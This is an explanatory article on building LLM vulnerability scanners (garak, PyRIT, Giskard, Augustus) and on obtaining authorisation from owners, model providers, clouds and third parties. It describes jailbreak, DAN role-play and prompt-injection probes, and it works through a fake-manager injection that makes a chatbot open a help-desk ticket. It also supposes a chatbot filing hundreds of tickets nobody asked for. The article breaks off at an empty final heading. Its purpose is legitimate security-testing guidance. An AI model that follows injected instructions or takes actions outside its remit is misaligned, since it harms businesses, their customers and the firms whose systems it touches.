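# Designing a vulnerability scanner for language model endpoints that is safe to run only on authorised targets

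## What does a vulnerability scanner for language model endpoints do?

A vulnerability scanner for language model endpoints sends adversarial text to a running language model, or to an application built on one, and scores the replies for failures. Companies use scanners to find weaknesses in their own chatbots and assistants before attackers do. Scanners work equally well for attackers, because sending text to an address and reading the reply requires no proof of ownership. A scanner's designer therefore has to decide whose permission a scan needs, how the scanner checks that permission, how much working attack material it contains, who may have the scanner, and what happens to the weaknesses it finds.

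An endpoint is a network address where a person or program can send text to a language model, or to an application built on one, and receive a reply. The chat box on an airline's website sends messages to an endpoint, OpenAI provides endpoints to paying developers, and a student can run one on a spare server. The target of a scan is the endpoint and everything behind it: the model, the instructions its builder wrote for it, the documents it can read and any tools it can use.

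Much of what scanners send consists of attempted jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its rules forbid, such as working malware from a model trained to refuse such requests. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application builder's. The attacker may type the injection into the chat, or may leave it in a web page or email that the application will read later, in which case the user is the victim. Many prompts are both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

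### The parts of a scanner

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, described an open-source scanner of that name, which NVIDIA backs. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined garak and three rival scanners and found that all four are built around a collection of pairs, each consisting of an attacker that supplies prompts and an evaluator that judges the replies. garak has more parts than that, and its names for them have become fairly standard.

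The generator is the connection to the target. It sends a prompt, returns the text of the reply, and handles logins, time-outs and retries. The target can be anything that turns input into text, such as a commercial service, a model file on the tester's laptop or a few lines of Python. A general connector for web addresses covers targets that don't have their own. In garak, its settings specify the address, an access key if needed, the format of the request and where the text sits in the reply, but not who owns the address.

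Each probe holds attacks aimed at one kind of failure. Some of garak's probes hide instructions in an encoding such as base64, some ask for malware, and others try to make the model recite its training data. One asks for programming help to see whether the model recommends a software package that does not exist, since an attacker could register the invented name and publish hostile code under it. Garak represents each try as an attempt, which its *Key Concepts and Classes* defines as an object that carries the prompt to the generator and brings the replies back.

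Buffs can alter the prompts between the probe and the generator. A buff might lowercase, paraphrase, translate or encode a prompt, so that one written attack becomes several. Security testers have long used a similar technique on ordinary software, called fuzzing, in which they vary an input until something breaks.

A detector checks the replies for one failure mode, and an evaluator turns the detector's scores into pass and fail counts. The harness runs the whole sequence. By default, the garak harness goes through the selected probes, looks up the suitable detectors named in each one, and passes the replies to those detectors.

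### One prompt, from probe to report line

garak includes a probe, test.Test, whose only purpose is to check that the program runs. It holds eight harmless strings, as garak lists them, among them "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". In garak's *Basic test* the maintainers print the output of a run from August 2024 that sends these strings to a dummy target, one that returns an empty reply to everything.

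The user types a single command that names the target and the probe. garak loads the generator, opens a report file and queues the probe. The probe wraps the sentence about the fox in an attempt, which has status 0 as long as the target has not received it. No buffs are active, so the sentence goes out as written. It goes out ten times, because language models answer differently from one request to the next and a single reply reveals little about a tendency. Ten empty replies come back and the attempt moves to status 1. The detector for this probe, always.Pass, passes anything, so it passes all ten, and the attempt reaches status 2. The other seven strings go through the same steps. The evaluator then pools eight prompts times ten replies into one line:

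`test.Test    always.Pass: PASS  ok on 80/80`

The run took 1.62 seconds. With the present default of five replies per prompt the same line would end in 40/40.

A real probe produces lines of the same form. garak's *Reading the results* describes a scan from July 2023 in which a profanity probe drew twenty replies from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model that was old by then. Several keyword detectors checked the same twenty replies. One that searches for insults referring to animals found none and reported a pass. Another, which searches for insults about mental disability, flagged three replies and reported FAIL, with 17 of 20 replies passing and a failure rate of 15%. The number of failures in a report therefore depends partly on how many detectors the tester chose to run. A target can also fail by not answering. Some probes state a falsehood and expect the model to refute it, so the dummy target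 that never answers fails them, as garak's maintainers point out.

The full report keeps every prompt, reply and score, and a web page summarises it. A separate hit log lists only the attempts that produced a hit, meaning a reply that a detector has marked as a failure but nobody has yet confirmed. The hit log needs careful handling because it is effectively a list of prompts that probably work against one particular system, and a scanner in regular use accumulates more of them. Derczynski and colleagues also designed garak so that a user can train its attack-writing model further on logged hits.

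Scores need careful reading. In garak's *FAQ* the maintainers answer the question whether results have scientific validity with a plain "No": a higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes do not share a scale. A pass rate can also understate the danger. Suppose a jailbreak works on one reply in five. The pooled failure rate is a mild-looking 20%, yet an attacker who tries five times gets through. For this reason the maintainers added a measure called hit@k, which they explain in garak's *Reporting*: the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a hit. They follow an estimator that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 for code-writing models. If n replies to a prompt contain c hits, then

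hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 5 and c = 1, hit@1 is 0.2, hit@2 is 0.4 and hit@5 is 1. garak averages the result over all prompts.

### Where the attacks come from

The simplest probes send every target a fixed list of prompts, which contributors copy from published attacks that have worked. Brokman and colleagues call these static attacks. They are repeatable and take few resources to run, and an owner can read them before agreeing to a scan. But they become less effective over time because model developers train against the same published prompts. A target may then score well on the list and still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has written down yet.

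An adaptive probe uses a second model to write the attacks during the scan. In garak's early version, atkgen, the attacking model writes a message, the target replies, and the attacking model uses that reply to write its next message. Derczynski and colleagues trained the attacker using a public collection of dialogues in which people had tried to make an Anthropic model misbehave. They used a detector to find the exchanges that had led to toxic replies, then trained GPT-2 to write similar attacks. In dialogues of five exchanges, the rate of toxic text was 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta, 17.0% for GPT-2, 2.9% for GPT-4 and 1.0% for GPT-3.5. All of these targets are now several generations old. Another small model judged the replies, and the rates for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are low enough that a handful of misjudged replies might account for them. The experiment does show that feeding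 the target's replies back to the attacking model works, even when the attacker is very weak.

Other scanners extended the idea. In PyRIT, Microsoft's framework, one model attacks the target over several turns, while another decides after each reply whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. Giskard, from the French company of the same name, starts from the user's description of the target. One model lists requirements that such a target should meet, and another writes prompts meant to make the target violate them.

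Adaptive attacks find vulnerabilities that a static list of attacks misses, but they are harder to authorise. The target's owner can't inspect them in advance, as they could with a static list, because the scanner creates them during the scan. The owner can only agree to a goal, a volume and some limits.

### How a detector decides

Keyword detectors search a reply for particular strings. "DAN" jailbreaks, for example, ask the model to role-play as a version of itself without rules. To detect them, garak searches for phrases such as "Developer Mode" that a model tends to produce when it has accepted the role. The detector for invented software packages checks each recommended name against PyPI, the public index of Python packages. These methods are fast, and anyone can see why they flagged a reply. However, they detect only what their developers anticipated. Derczynski and colleagues compare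 this weakness with that of signature-based virus scanners.

Model-based detectors use another model to judge the reply. This can be a small classifier trained to recognise toxic text, or a full language model that receives the reply, usually with the original prompt and the requirements, and returns a verdict, sometimes with a written explanation. Such a model can judge phrasing that no keyword list covers, but it needs more computation and its verdict may vary. In garak a detector returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score that reaches the threshold, 0.5 by default, counts as a hit. Detectors of both kinds make enough mistakes that a person has to confirm a hit before anyone treats it as a weakness.

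### No policy, no failure

Even a perfect detector could not settle whether a reply is a security problem, because that depends on the application. A violent scene may be just what an assistant for thriller writers should produce, but a serious fault in a homework helper for children. Derczynski and colleagues conclude that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode." They build on Wallace and colleagues (2024), who described attacks as conflicts between what the application's builder wants and what a user or an outside tool tells the model to do. If nobody knows what the builder wants, no reply can violate it. Derczynski and colleagues therefore consider getting adversarial content out of a model with no policy perhaps bad form, but not a security issue.

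Only someone who knows the endpoint's policy can tell which hits are findings, and that is normally the owner or someone working with the owner. A stranger scanning without permission would usually have to guess what the hits mean.

Taken literally, though, the claim goes too far. It implies that a system whose owner had written no rules could not fail, even if its chatbot passed one customer's conversations to another. The customers had no say in the policy, but the leak still affects them. Derczynski and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept "otherwise explicit knowledge" of the builder's intentions in place of a document, and few builders intend to leak their customers' data. It seems best to apply the claim only to content, where context determines what counts as a failure, and to treat leaks and unauthorised actions as failures unless the owner has a reason to say otherwise.

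garak's maintainers have since given the word another meaning. In garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, a feature they describe as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026, a policy records how a model behaves when nobody attacks it. If a model writes hate speech on a plain request, a role-play that obtains hate speech has demonstrated nothing about the role-play. The feature accordingly separates the technique of an attack from its intent, meaning the behaviour it tries to bring out, so that a tester can combine one technique with many intents. This makes for better experiments. But an observed policy describes only what a target does, and the tester still has to find out from the owner what it is allowed to do.

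### The scanners of late 2026

Since 2024 the field has moved from single prompts to whole conversations, and from chatbots to agents, which are models that operate tools. The main scanners in use are these:

- garak remains the widest free collection of ready-made probes from a large company. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* records three releases between May and September 2026, the latest being version 0.17.0.
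- PyRIT is the usual choice for longer attacks. The security firm Praetorian singles out its support for Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, and TAP, which branches into many variants of an attack and pursues the promising ones. 8kSec, a training company, recommends garak for a fast first pass and PyRIT for depth.
- promptfoo offers free scanning, and Sacra, an investment research firm, expects its maker to earn money from dashboards, team features and continuous monitoring.
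- Giskard exists in two forms. In Giskard's *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* the company contrasts its open-source scanner, with nine detectors, with a commercial one whose attacking agents adapt over several turns and cover more than 40 probes.
- Augustus, a newer open-source scanner from Praetorian, keeps garak's division into generators, probes, detectors and buffs. Its makers advertise over 210 probes in the Augustus documentation, against 160 or more for garak, though a count of probes says little about how different they are from one another.

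Scanners have also become components of larger products. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes how the company's AI platform uses garak probes, with translation into other languages as one of the attack strategies. The version of garak in the 2024 paper worked only in English. DefectDojo, a program in which security teams track vulnerabilities, imports garak's hit logs directly, so a finding can enter a company's records before anyone has read the model's reply. According to DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, the program merges hits that share a probe, target and detector into one finding.

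### How a scan differs from a port scan

Derczynski and colleagues compare garak, a vulnerability scanner for language models, to two older tools. They liken its mechanics to those of Nmap, which discovers the machines and services on a network by sending them packets and analysing the responses, except that garak sends prompts. They liken its growing stock of contributed attacks to Metasploit, a framework that collects working exploits for known software flaws so that testers can run them against a system.

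Metasploit is a better guide than Nmap to questions of permission. Nmap's basic use is a port scan, which tries the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections and can find that one is open without using it further. A scanner for language models generally has to go further, because the ordinary way to learn whether a jailbreak works is to send it, and if it works, the target has already produced the forbidden text. Derczynski and colleagues also compared garak to Metasploit when they wrote that garak can affect production systems and needs proper authorisation.

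The requests also cost far more than those in a port scan, which a machine can answer with almost no work, because a model has to compute a reply to every prompt. The tester pays for this computation when using a paid key, but the operator pays if the endpoint is open and needs no key. garak's maintainers estimate that a default run sends 80,000 or more requests. Sent one at a time, these often take days and sometimes weeks, so the maintainers recommend sending up to 32 at once to remote targets. They also advise users to contact the endpoint's operator before going much higher, because dropped requests will show up on the operator's dashboards. By default, garak labels each web request with its name and version, but any user can change the label.

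A scan can also leave harmful text in the logs of both the tester and the operator, because many probes succeed when the target writes slurs, threats or malware. Providers may treat the scan as abuse. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for Cohere's models because the company's interface rejected their attack prompts as too toxic.

The difference is largest when the target can act. An assistant with access to email may respond to a successful injection by sending an email to a real person. In 2024, garak left wider system problems, such as code execution and weak access controls, to other tools, although it already had a probe for covert requests to send conversations to an outside server. Newer scanners test agents deliberately. For example, Praetorian's *Augustus* (2026) gained probes in July 2026 for agents' use of tools and for hijacking their choice of tool. A scanner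 that reads only the text of replies may miss an action, because the target can call a tool and then reply with a refusal.

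## Who can authorise a scan?

For most endpoints, no single party can authorise a whole scan. A company that puts a chatbot on its website usually owns only part of the target and rents the rest from other firms, which have their own rules about testing. Each firm can give permission only for its own part.

Suppose a furniture retailer wants to hire a security firm to scan its support chatbot with garak. The retailer wrote the chatbot's instructions and runs its code on machines rented from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The code sends each customer's message to Claude, Anthropic's model, and shows the reply. If a customer reports a broken chair, Claude opens a ticket in another software firm's help-desk system, where the retailer's staff read it. The chatbot can also look up orders, which contain names, addresses and purchases.

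### The parties behind one endpoint

The scan needs the retailer's consent because the retailer owns the application. The retailer can let the testers attack its instructions and code, tell them which replies count as failures, and accept Anthropic's charge for each prompt. But it can't exempt the testers from Anthropic's rules or let them fill another firm's help-desk system with false complaints.

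Anthropic, as the model provider, can permit attempts to jailbreak Claude and can tell its own enforcement staff to expect them. It cannot authorise access to the retailer's order records. An owner who runs a downloaded model usually doesn't need the model provider's permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that Meta's Llama models are popular with researchers because researchers can attack their own copy without losing an account. The licence may still impose conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended access for anyone who used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

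As the cloud host, Microsoft can allow or cut off attack traffic on the machines it rents out. But in its Azure guidance on penetration testing (authorised trial attacks on a system), Microsoft writes that it "doesn't grant authorization on the customer's behalf". A tester who relies on Microsoft's general permission therefore still needs permission from the customer who rents the machines.

The help-desk firm can allow test tickets in its system. The retailer's contract with it presumably covers genuine complaints, but probably not hundreds of automated ones containing hostile instructions. If the firm uses its own model to summarise tickets, an injection meant for Claude could also reach that model, which nobody has agreed to test.

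A scan also affects the retailer's customers, because the chatbot can read their orders. Each customer could consent only to the exposure of their own records, and asking them all is impractical. The retailer doesn't generally need their consent to test its security, and under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations are expected to test their security measures regularly. But this doesn't entitle the testers to read or keep whatever leaks. The simplest solution is for the retailer to add invented customers with invented orders, and for the testers to target those records.

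Testers are also bound by their own suppliers' rules. Microsoft's rules apply to anyone who launches tests from Azure machines, even if the target is somewhere else. An adaptive probe needs a model to write its attacks, so the model provider's terms apply too. If the security firm used Claude for this, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* would forbid it from finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system "without authorization of the system owner".

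### What the providers and clouds allow

The retailer's scan has to comply with model providers' rules, which mostly restrict what a tester may send, and with cloud providers' rules, which mostly restrict whose machines a tester may test.

Anthropic has the most explicit rule on jailbreaks. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced a new version of the policy, effective 12 November 2026. Under the new version, users may not bypass the guardrails in Anthropic's products, for example by "jailbreaking or prompt injection", without "prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy's definition of users includes developers who pay for direct access, customers who reach Claude through a cloud, and "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". By that definition, the security firm becomes a user of Claude when it types into the retailer's chat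 box. It is less clear whether a court would hold the firm to a policy it never accepted.

Anthropic's policy also allows security testing on systems that the tester owns or operates, or with the system owner's authorisation. But this exception begins "This section does not prohibit", and it is in the section on using Claude to compromise computers. The ban on jailbreaks is in a different section, which has no such exception. Read literally, the policy lets the retailer authorise tests of its own code and order lookup, but the retailer needs Anthropic's permission before anyone runs a jailbreak probe.

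Anthropic probably doesn't pursue every customer who tries a few role-play prompts on their own chatbot. Thousands of such prompts in a week are more likely to attract attention. Anthropic reserves the right to throttle, suspend or terminate access when it suspects a violation. Since the testers' prompts reach Claude through the retailer's account, a suspension could take the chatbot down for real customers. A separate account for testing would prevent that, but the retailer should tell Anthropic about it, because the policy also forbids creating several accounts to avoid detection.

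OpenAI spreads its rules over several programmes. On an undated help page, it refers testers to a disclosure policy that explains how to "Request authorization for testing". It also runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. As of July 2024, OpenAI promised safe harbour in its security bounty terms for "vulnerability research conducted according to these guidelines". A newer bounty covers safety problems, but OpenAI states that "jailbreaks are out of scope for this program". It occasionally invites researchers to apply for private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A technique that is out of scope for a bounty isn't necessarily forbidden, but the bounty gives researchers no clear permission to use it.

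Google's general Terms of Service of May 2024 treat jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection as abuse, except within Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported that providers' policies did not let outside researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security.

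Microsoft is more welcoming of testing. In its Security Testing Rules of Engagement, an undated page that covers its AI services, it encourages attempts at "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt" (the instructions a developer gives a model). Testers must stay within "your own tenant or assets for which you have explicit authorization" (a tenant is one customer's partition of the cloud). Microsoft forbids testing other customers' systems without their permission, and running automated tests that generate "excessive traffic". Extracting training data, which some of garak's probes attempt, also requires explicit permission. Microsoft's permission doesn't cover GitHub and LinkedIn, which it owns but which have separate processes.

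Customers have been able to test their own resources on Azure without Microsoft's prior approval since 15 June 2017. Amazon's cloud, AWS, has a similar but more narrowly worded rule. In its undated page *Vulnerability Reporting*, AWS welcomes customers' tests of their own AWS infrastructure "without prior approval for listed services". The list matters for support chatbots because it omits Connect Customer, an AWS service for running customer contact centres. In that service's undated documentation, AWS writes that it "does not support any customer security or penetration tests", because of the risk of damage. If the retailer had built its chatbot on Connect Customer, its own signature would not be enough to authorise a scan of that service.

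Providers also give developers advice that is hard to reconcile with a ban on adversarial prompts. Microsoft, for example, calls red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) a best practice for anyone who builds on language models. A developer who follows this advice with another provider's model may violate that provider's terms.

### Whose permission each probe needs

The table below is a rough guide to the permissions needed to scan the retailer's chatbot. Every row assumes the retailer has agreed, and the second column lists who else the testers need to ask.

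| Kind of probe | Further permission | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that tempt the model to invent facts or software packages | None, within normal volume limits | These are ordinary questions, so nothing special is needed |
| Attempts to extract the chatbot's instructions | Probably the model provider | The instructions belong to the retailer, but many of the techniques are prompt injections |
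| Jailbreaks that ask for forbidden content | The model provider | Agree beforehand which subjects are off limits |
| Attempts to make the model recite training data | The model provider | Leave these out unless the provider wants them, since the retailer can't fix the model |
| Injections that make the chatbot open or change tickets | The model provider and the help-desk firm | Use a test account in the help-desk system |
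| Attempts to read another customer's order | The model provider, if the probe uses injection | Use only invented customers |
| Floods of requests meant to overload the service | No permission is available on Azure | Microsoft forbids denial-of-service tests whatever the owner says |

In the fifth row, the tester types a message that claims to come from a manager and tells the chatbot to open a ticket containing a canary, a harmless marker string. The retailer's code, on Azure, passes the message to Claude. If Claude follows the instruction, it calls the ticket tool, and the help-desk firm's system stores the string. The injection worked if the string appears in the test account. A successful test therefore involves systems that belong to the retailer, Microsoft, Anthropic and the help-desk firm. Microsoft's standing rules permit its part of the test if the traffic is moderate, but the other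 three have to agree.

The kind of probe is only a rough guide to whose permission the testers need, because the target may do something that the probe didn't ask for. Suppose a probe is meant only to make the chatbot swear. Claude might decide that it is dealing with an abusive customer and open a ticket to warn the staff. If it did this for each of several hundred prompts, the help-desk firm would receive hundreds of tickets. The testers therefore need to disconnect the ticketing tool or get the help-desk firm's permission for every probe that runs while it is connected.

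The retailer needs fewer permissions if it builds a test copy of the chatbot with a dummy ticket system and invented orders in the database. Then only the retailer and Anthropic have to agree to the jailbreak and injection probes. But the copy can't show how the real ticket system handles hostile text, so it would be sensible to run most of the scan on the copy, then ask the help-desk firm to allow a few confirmed injections against the real system.

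### What a written authorisation contains

On Azure, a security firm that tests someone else's system needs "explicit written authorization from the resource owner". Microsoft advises recording it in the service agreement before testing begins. Azure's automated abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate tests, and the tester is then supposed to reply with the customer's authorisation and a description of the activity it covers. The document should therefore be specific enough for an abuse team unfamiliar with the test to tell whether particular traffic was allowed.

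For the retailer's scan, it should settle at least these points:

- The scope gives the exact address of the chat endpoint, the model behind it, and the accounts and tools that the testers may touch. It also lists what they must leave alone, such as the live help-desk system. Anything it doesn't mention is out of scope.
- The dates include start and end times and a time zone. Permission should lapse early if the retailer changes the model or connects a new tool, because the testers would then be scanning a target that nobody assessed.
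- The document names the permitted probe classes and the scanner's version. For adaptive probes it also states the goal, the maximum length of a conversation and the forbidden subjects.
- The volume is a total number of requests, a limit on how many the scanner may send at once, and a limit on cost. At one cent per exchange, a default garak run of 80,000 requests would cost the retailer 800 dollars. Microsoft gives no figure for "excessive traffic", so the retailer and the testers have to choose a cautious one.
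- Each side names a contact who can stop the scan and whom the other can reach for as long as it runs. The testers also need to know whom to call at Anthropic and at the help-desk firm.
- The handling of output covers who may read the report and the hit log, where the testers store them and when they delete them. It should also cover copies that a third party receives, for example when a hosted model judges the replies.
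- The stop conditions describe events after which the testers must end the scan without waiting for instructions. Real customer data in a reply is one, and so are an action outside the test account, a rise in errors for ordinary customers, and a warning from Anthropic or Microsoft.
- Someone with the authority to bind the retailer signs it, and the permissions from Anthropic and the help-desk firm are attached. The manager who looks after the chatbot may not have that authority.

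Existing rules for testers contain the most important stop condition. Microsoft requires anyone who accidentally reaches data they have no right to see to stop immediately, notify its security team, delete the data and mention the access in any vulnerability report. Longpre and colleagues propose nearly the same rule for AI research. Both rules depend on the tester noticing the access, which may not happen if a scanner runs unattended for several days and the testers read the results at the end.

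### Testers without an invitation

Researchers also test systems whose owners have not hired them. They want to know how products with millions of users behave, and they don't want to rely on the developers' own reports. They can't simply get the owner's signature, so they depend on what developers promise to outsiders in general.

Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked, among other things, whether each company had a programme for outside researchers, offered a safe harbour, explained how it enforced its rules, and let users appeal. None offered comprehensive protection. The existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and hateful output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and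 sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The team found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

They also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case they describe, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, showed that Midjourney's image generator produced what he called visual plagiarism, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. The team kept most of the other cases confidential to protect the researchers, so readers can't tell how many there were or what provoked them. Their account of how fear of suspension discourages research comes from informal conversations among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample excludes people who were put off before they started, so it could understate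 the problem. The comparison of policies is better evidence because anyone could check it against the published terms, though it describes the terms of early 2024.

Longpre and colleagues argue that strict terms deter the wrong people. Criminals ignore a ban on jailbreaks, while academics who need their accounts for other work obey it, so attackers may know more about a model's weaknesses than the people who would report them. Invitations from developers don't solve this, since developers choose whom to invite and have reasons to prefer friendly testers. The researchers point to weaknesses that outsiders found after release, including attacks in languages with little training data. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour. Many leading companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.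 In the Stanford brief, members of the same team described the companies' progress since then as uneven.

Developers have good reasons for restrictions too. A researcher and a criminal can send the same jailbreak, and the developer sees only the text. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account open, criminals would claim it. Checking each claim by hand would take a lot of work. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, and someone would have to find the researchers among them, though there is no reason to think there were many. A successful test can also be harmful in itself, because it may give the tester usable instructions for something dangerous. Longpre and colleagues themselves note that in some places it can be illegal to knowingly make a model produce certain content, even for research.

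To meet these objections, they propose two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and someone other than the developer would make the final decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith. That decision would be based on the researcher's conduct and made afterwards, so an attacker could not gain protection merely by claiming to be a researcher. In a technical safe harbour, the developer would also avoid suspending such researchers' accounts. This is more difficult, because suspensions happen long before anyone has judged the researcher's conduct. They therefore suggest that universities or non-profit organisations vet researchers in advance and give them access through keys that the developer can trace. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan already plays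 a similar role for research on data about Meta's users.

Vetting through universities has weaknesses that support the developers' side. It would help academics more than independent testers, and a developer could still choose only friendly universities. But restrictions are much easier to justify for an anonymous account that asks about pathogens than for the retailer, which has a contract with Anthropic, pays under its own name and wants to test its own product. A registered test account with agreed limits would deal with most of the risk for the retailer. Anthropic already runs a comparable scheme for security work, the Cyber Verification Program, through which approved users can get adjusted safeguards.

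### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI made the first change before the study was published. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. In February 2025 the Stanford brief again concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

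In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), an adopter agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes claims against them. Unlike most protections that existed in 2024, the promise explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety rules.

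HackerOne also addresses the complaint about sole discretion in its guidance. It tells organisations not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. If an organisation and a researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. They may still disagree after that, but the researcher at least has a standard to appeal to.

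The number of organisations that have adopted the AI safe harbour is unclear. The announcement names Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, but only as HackerOne's customers. New programmes on the platform get the older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default, but have to opt in to the AI version. Adopters display a badge on their programme page, so a tester can check organisations one at a time. Adopting the safe harbour doesn't widen a programme's scope, so if the retailer adopted it but left its chatbot off the list of systems open to testing, the chatbot would still be out of scope.

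The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. It could hardly do more, because a company that promises not to sue can give up only its own claims. If the retailer adopted the safe harbour, Anthropic could still suspend the account behind the chatbot, and the help-desk firm could still object to the false tickets. The retailer's duty to support the researcher would help in such a dispute but would not give the researcher immunity. A company also cannot promise that prosecutors will not bring charges under computer-misuse laws, though the US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting people for good-faith security research.

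The same limit applies to a model provider's permission. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, researchers who test these connections must comply with the terms of the third parties concerned. They therefore still have to ask the tool's owner, even though OpenAI has invited them to attack its own product.

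### The copyright exemption

Researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. They feared that a developer might describe a jailbreak as circumvention. They had some reason to expect aggressive arguments, because when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its products to gather evidence.

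The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. For the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee separately urged the Copyright Office to extend the existing exemption for security research to AI safety.

The Librarian of Congress rejected the AI exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the developers' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption from section 1201 would not solve them. This seems right about accounts, since a developer can suspend a researcher's account without relying on copyright law. An exemption would still have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit, and researchers can ask for it again in the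 next round, due to end in 2027.

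## Does an endpoint left open on the internet count as permission?

Leaving an endpoint open does not generally give strangers permission to scan it. The owner may want the public to use it, or may not know the public can reach it, and the two cases can look the same from outside. Criminal law is less clear. In the United States, a missing password may mean that a visitor commits no offence, while in Britain it matters much less. The leading cases in both countries are about databases, web pages and email, not prompts sent to a language model.

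### How many endpoints are open

Most counts of open endpoints concern Ollama, a free program for running language models on your own computer. It listens on port 11434 by default and has no built-in password check, so anyone who can reach that port can use the model.

The most careful count is *Ollama in the Wild*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Nankai University in China. They checked the port on every public IPv4 address once a day for a year, ending in February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, more than nine times the 16,059 they found on the last day. About a quarter appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five. Some of the addresses probably belonged to the same server at different times.

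Many of the other figures come from companies that sell protection. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, with 23,000 persistent hosts producing most of the activity. In Censys' *Ollama Drama*, the count fell to about 10,600 after the company excluded machines running more than 45 services at once. Censys suspected that many of these were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. Xu and colleagues counted any address that gave the expected response, so their count could include convincing honeypots.

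*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number, 320,102 services across 15 programs. The data came from FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, on 20 April 2025. The total includes 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool often used for work unrelated to language models. It also includes 155,423 Ollama servers, although Xu's direct scan found only 16,821 five days later. FOFA probably keeps records of servers that have since disappeared, so its figures are a poor guide to how many a scanner could reach on a given day.

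Intruder, a company that sells monitoring of exposed systems, published a survey of AI infrastructure in May 2026. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, explains that the company searched certificate logs, the public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption, for names beginning with "ai" or "llm" and names associated with popular AI programs. The search found about 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services. Marr acknowledges that the sample misses anyone who chose a different name. He calls the AI infrastructure more exposed and misconfigured than any other software Intruder has investigated, but the share of installations without authentication varies widely by product. Intruder found no authentication on 1,652 of about 5,200 Ollama servers (32%), 92 of 2,650 installations of Flowise, a program for building agents (3%), and 24 of 12,000 installations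 of Open WebUI, a chat interface (0.2%).

Marr also writes that the problem is growing, because 31% of the queried Ollama servers answered a prompt, compared with 18% in an earlier study by Cisco. The two percentages measure different things, because Intruder sent prompts only to servers that listed a model, while Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* reported that roughly 20% of about 1,100 exposed servers were hosting any models.

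In September 2026 Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections, reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Paganini (2026) writes in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, meaning the web server itself asks for credentials. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because a program can show its own login page instead, as Open WebUI normally does.

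Researchers have also started counting MCP servers, which offer tools to models. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports that Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Such a large rise in eight days may partly reflect better detection. About 90 of the services advertised a tool that runs commands on the host machine.

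### Why owners leave them open

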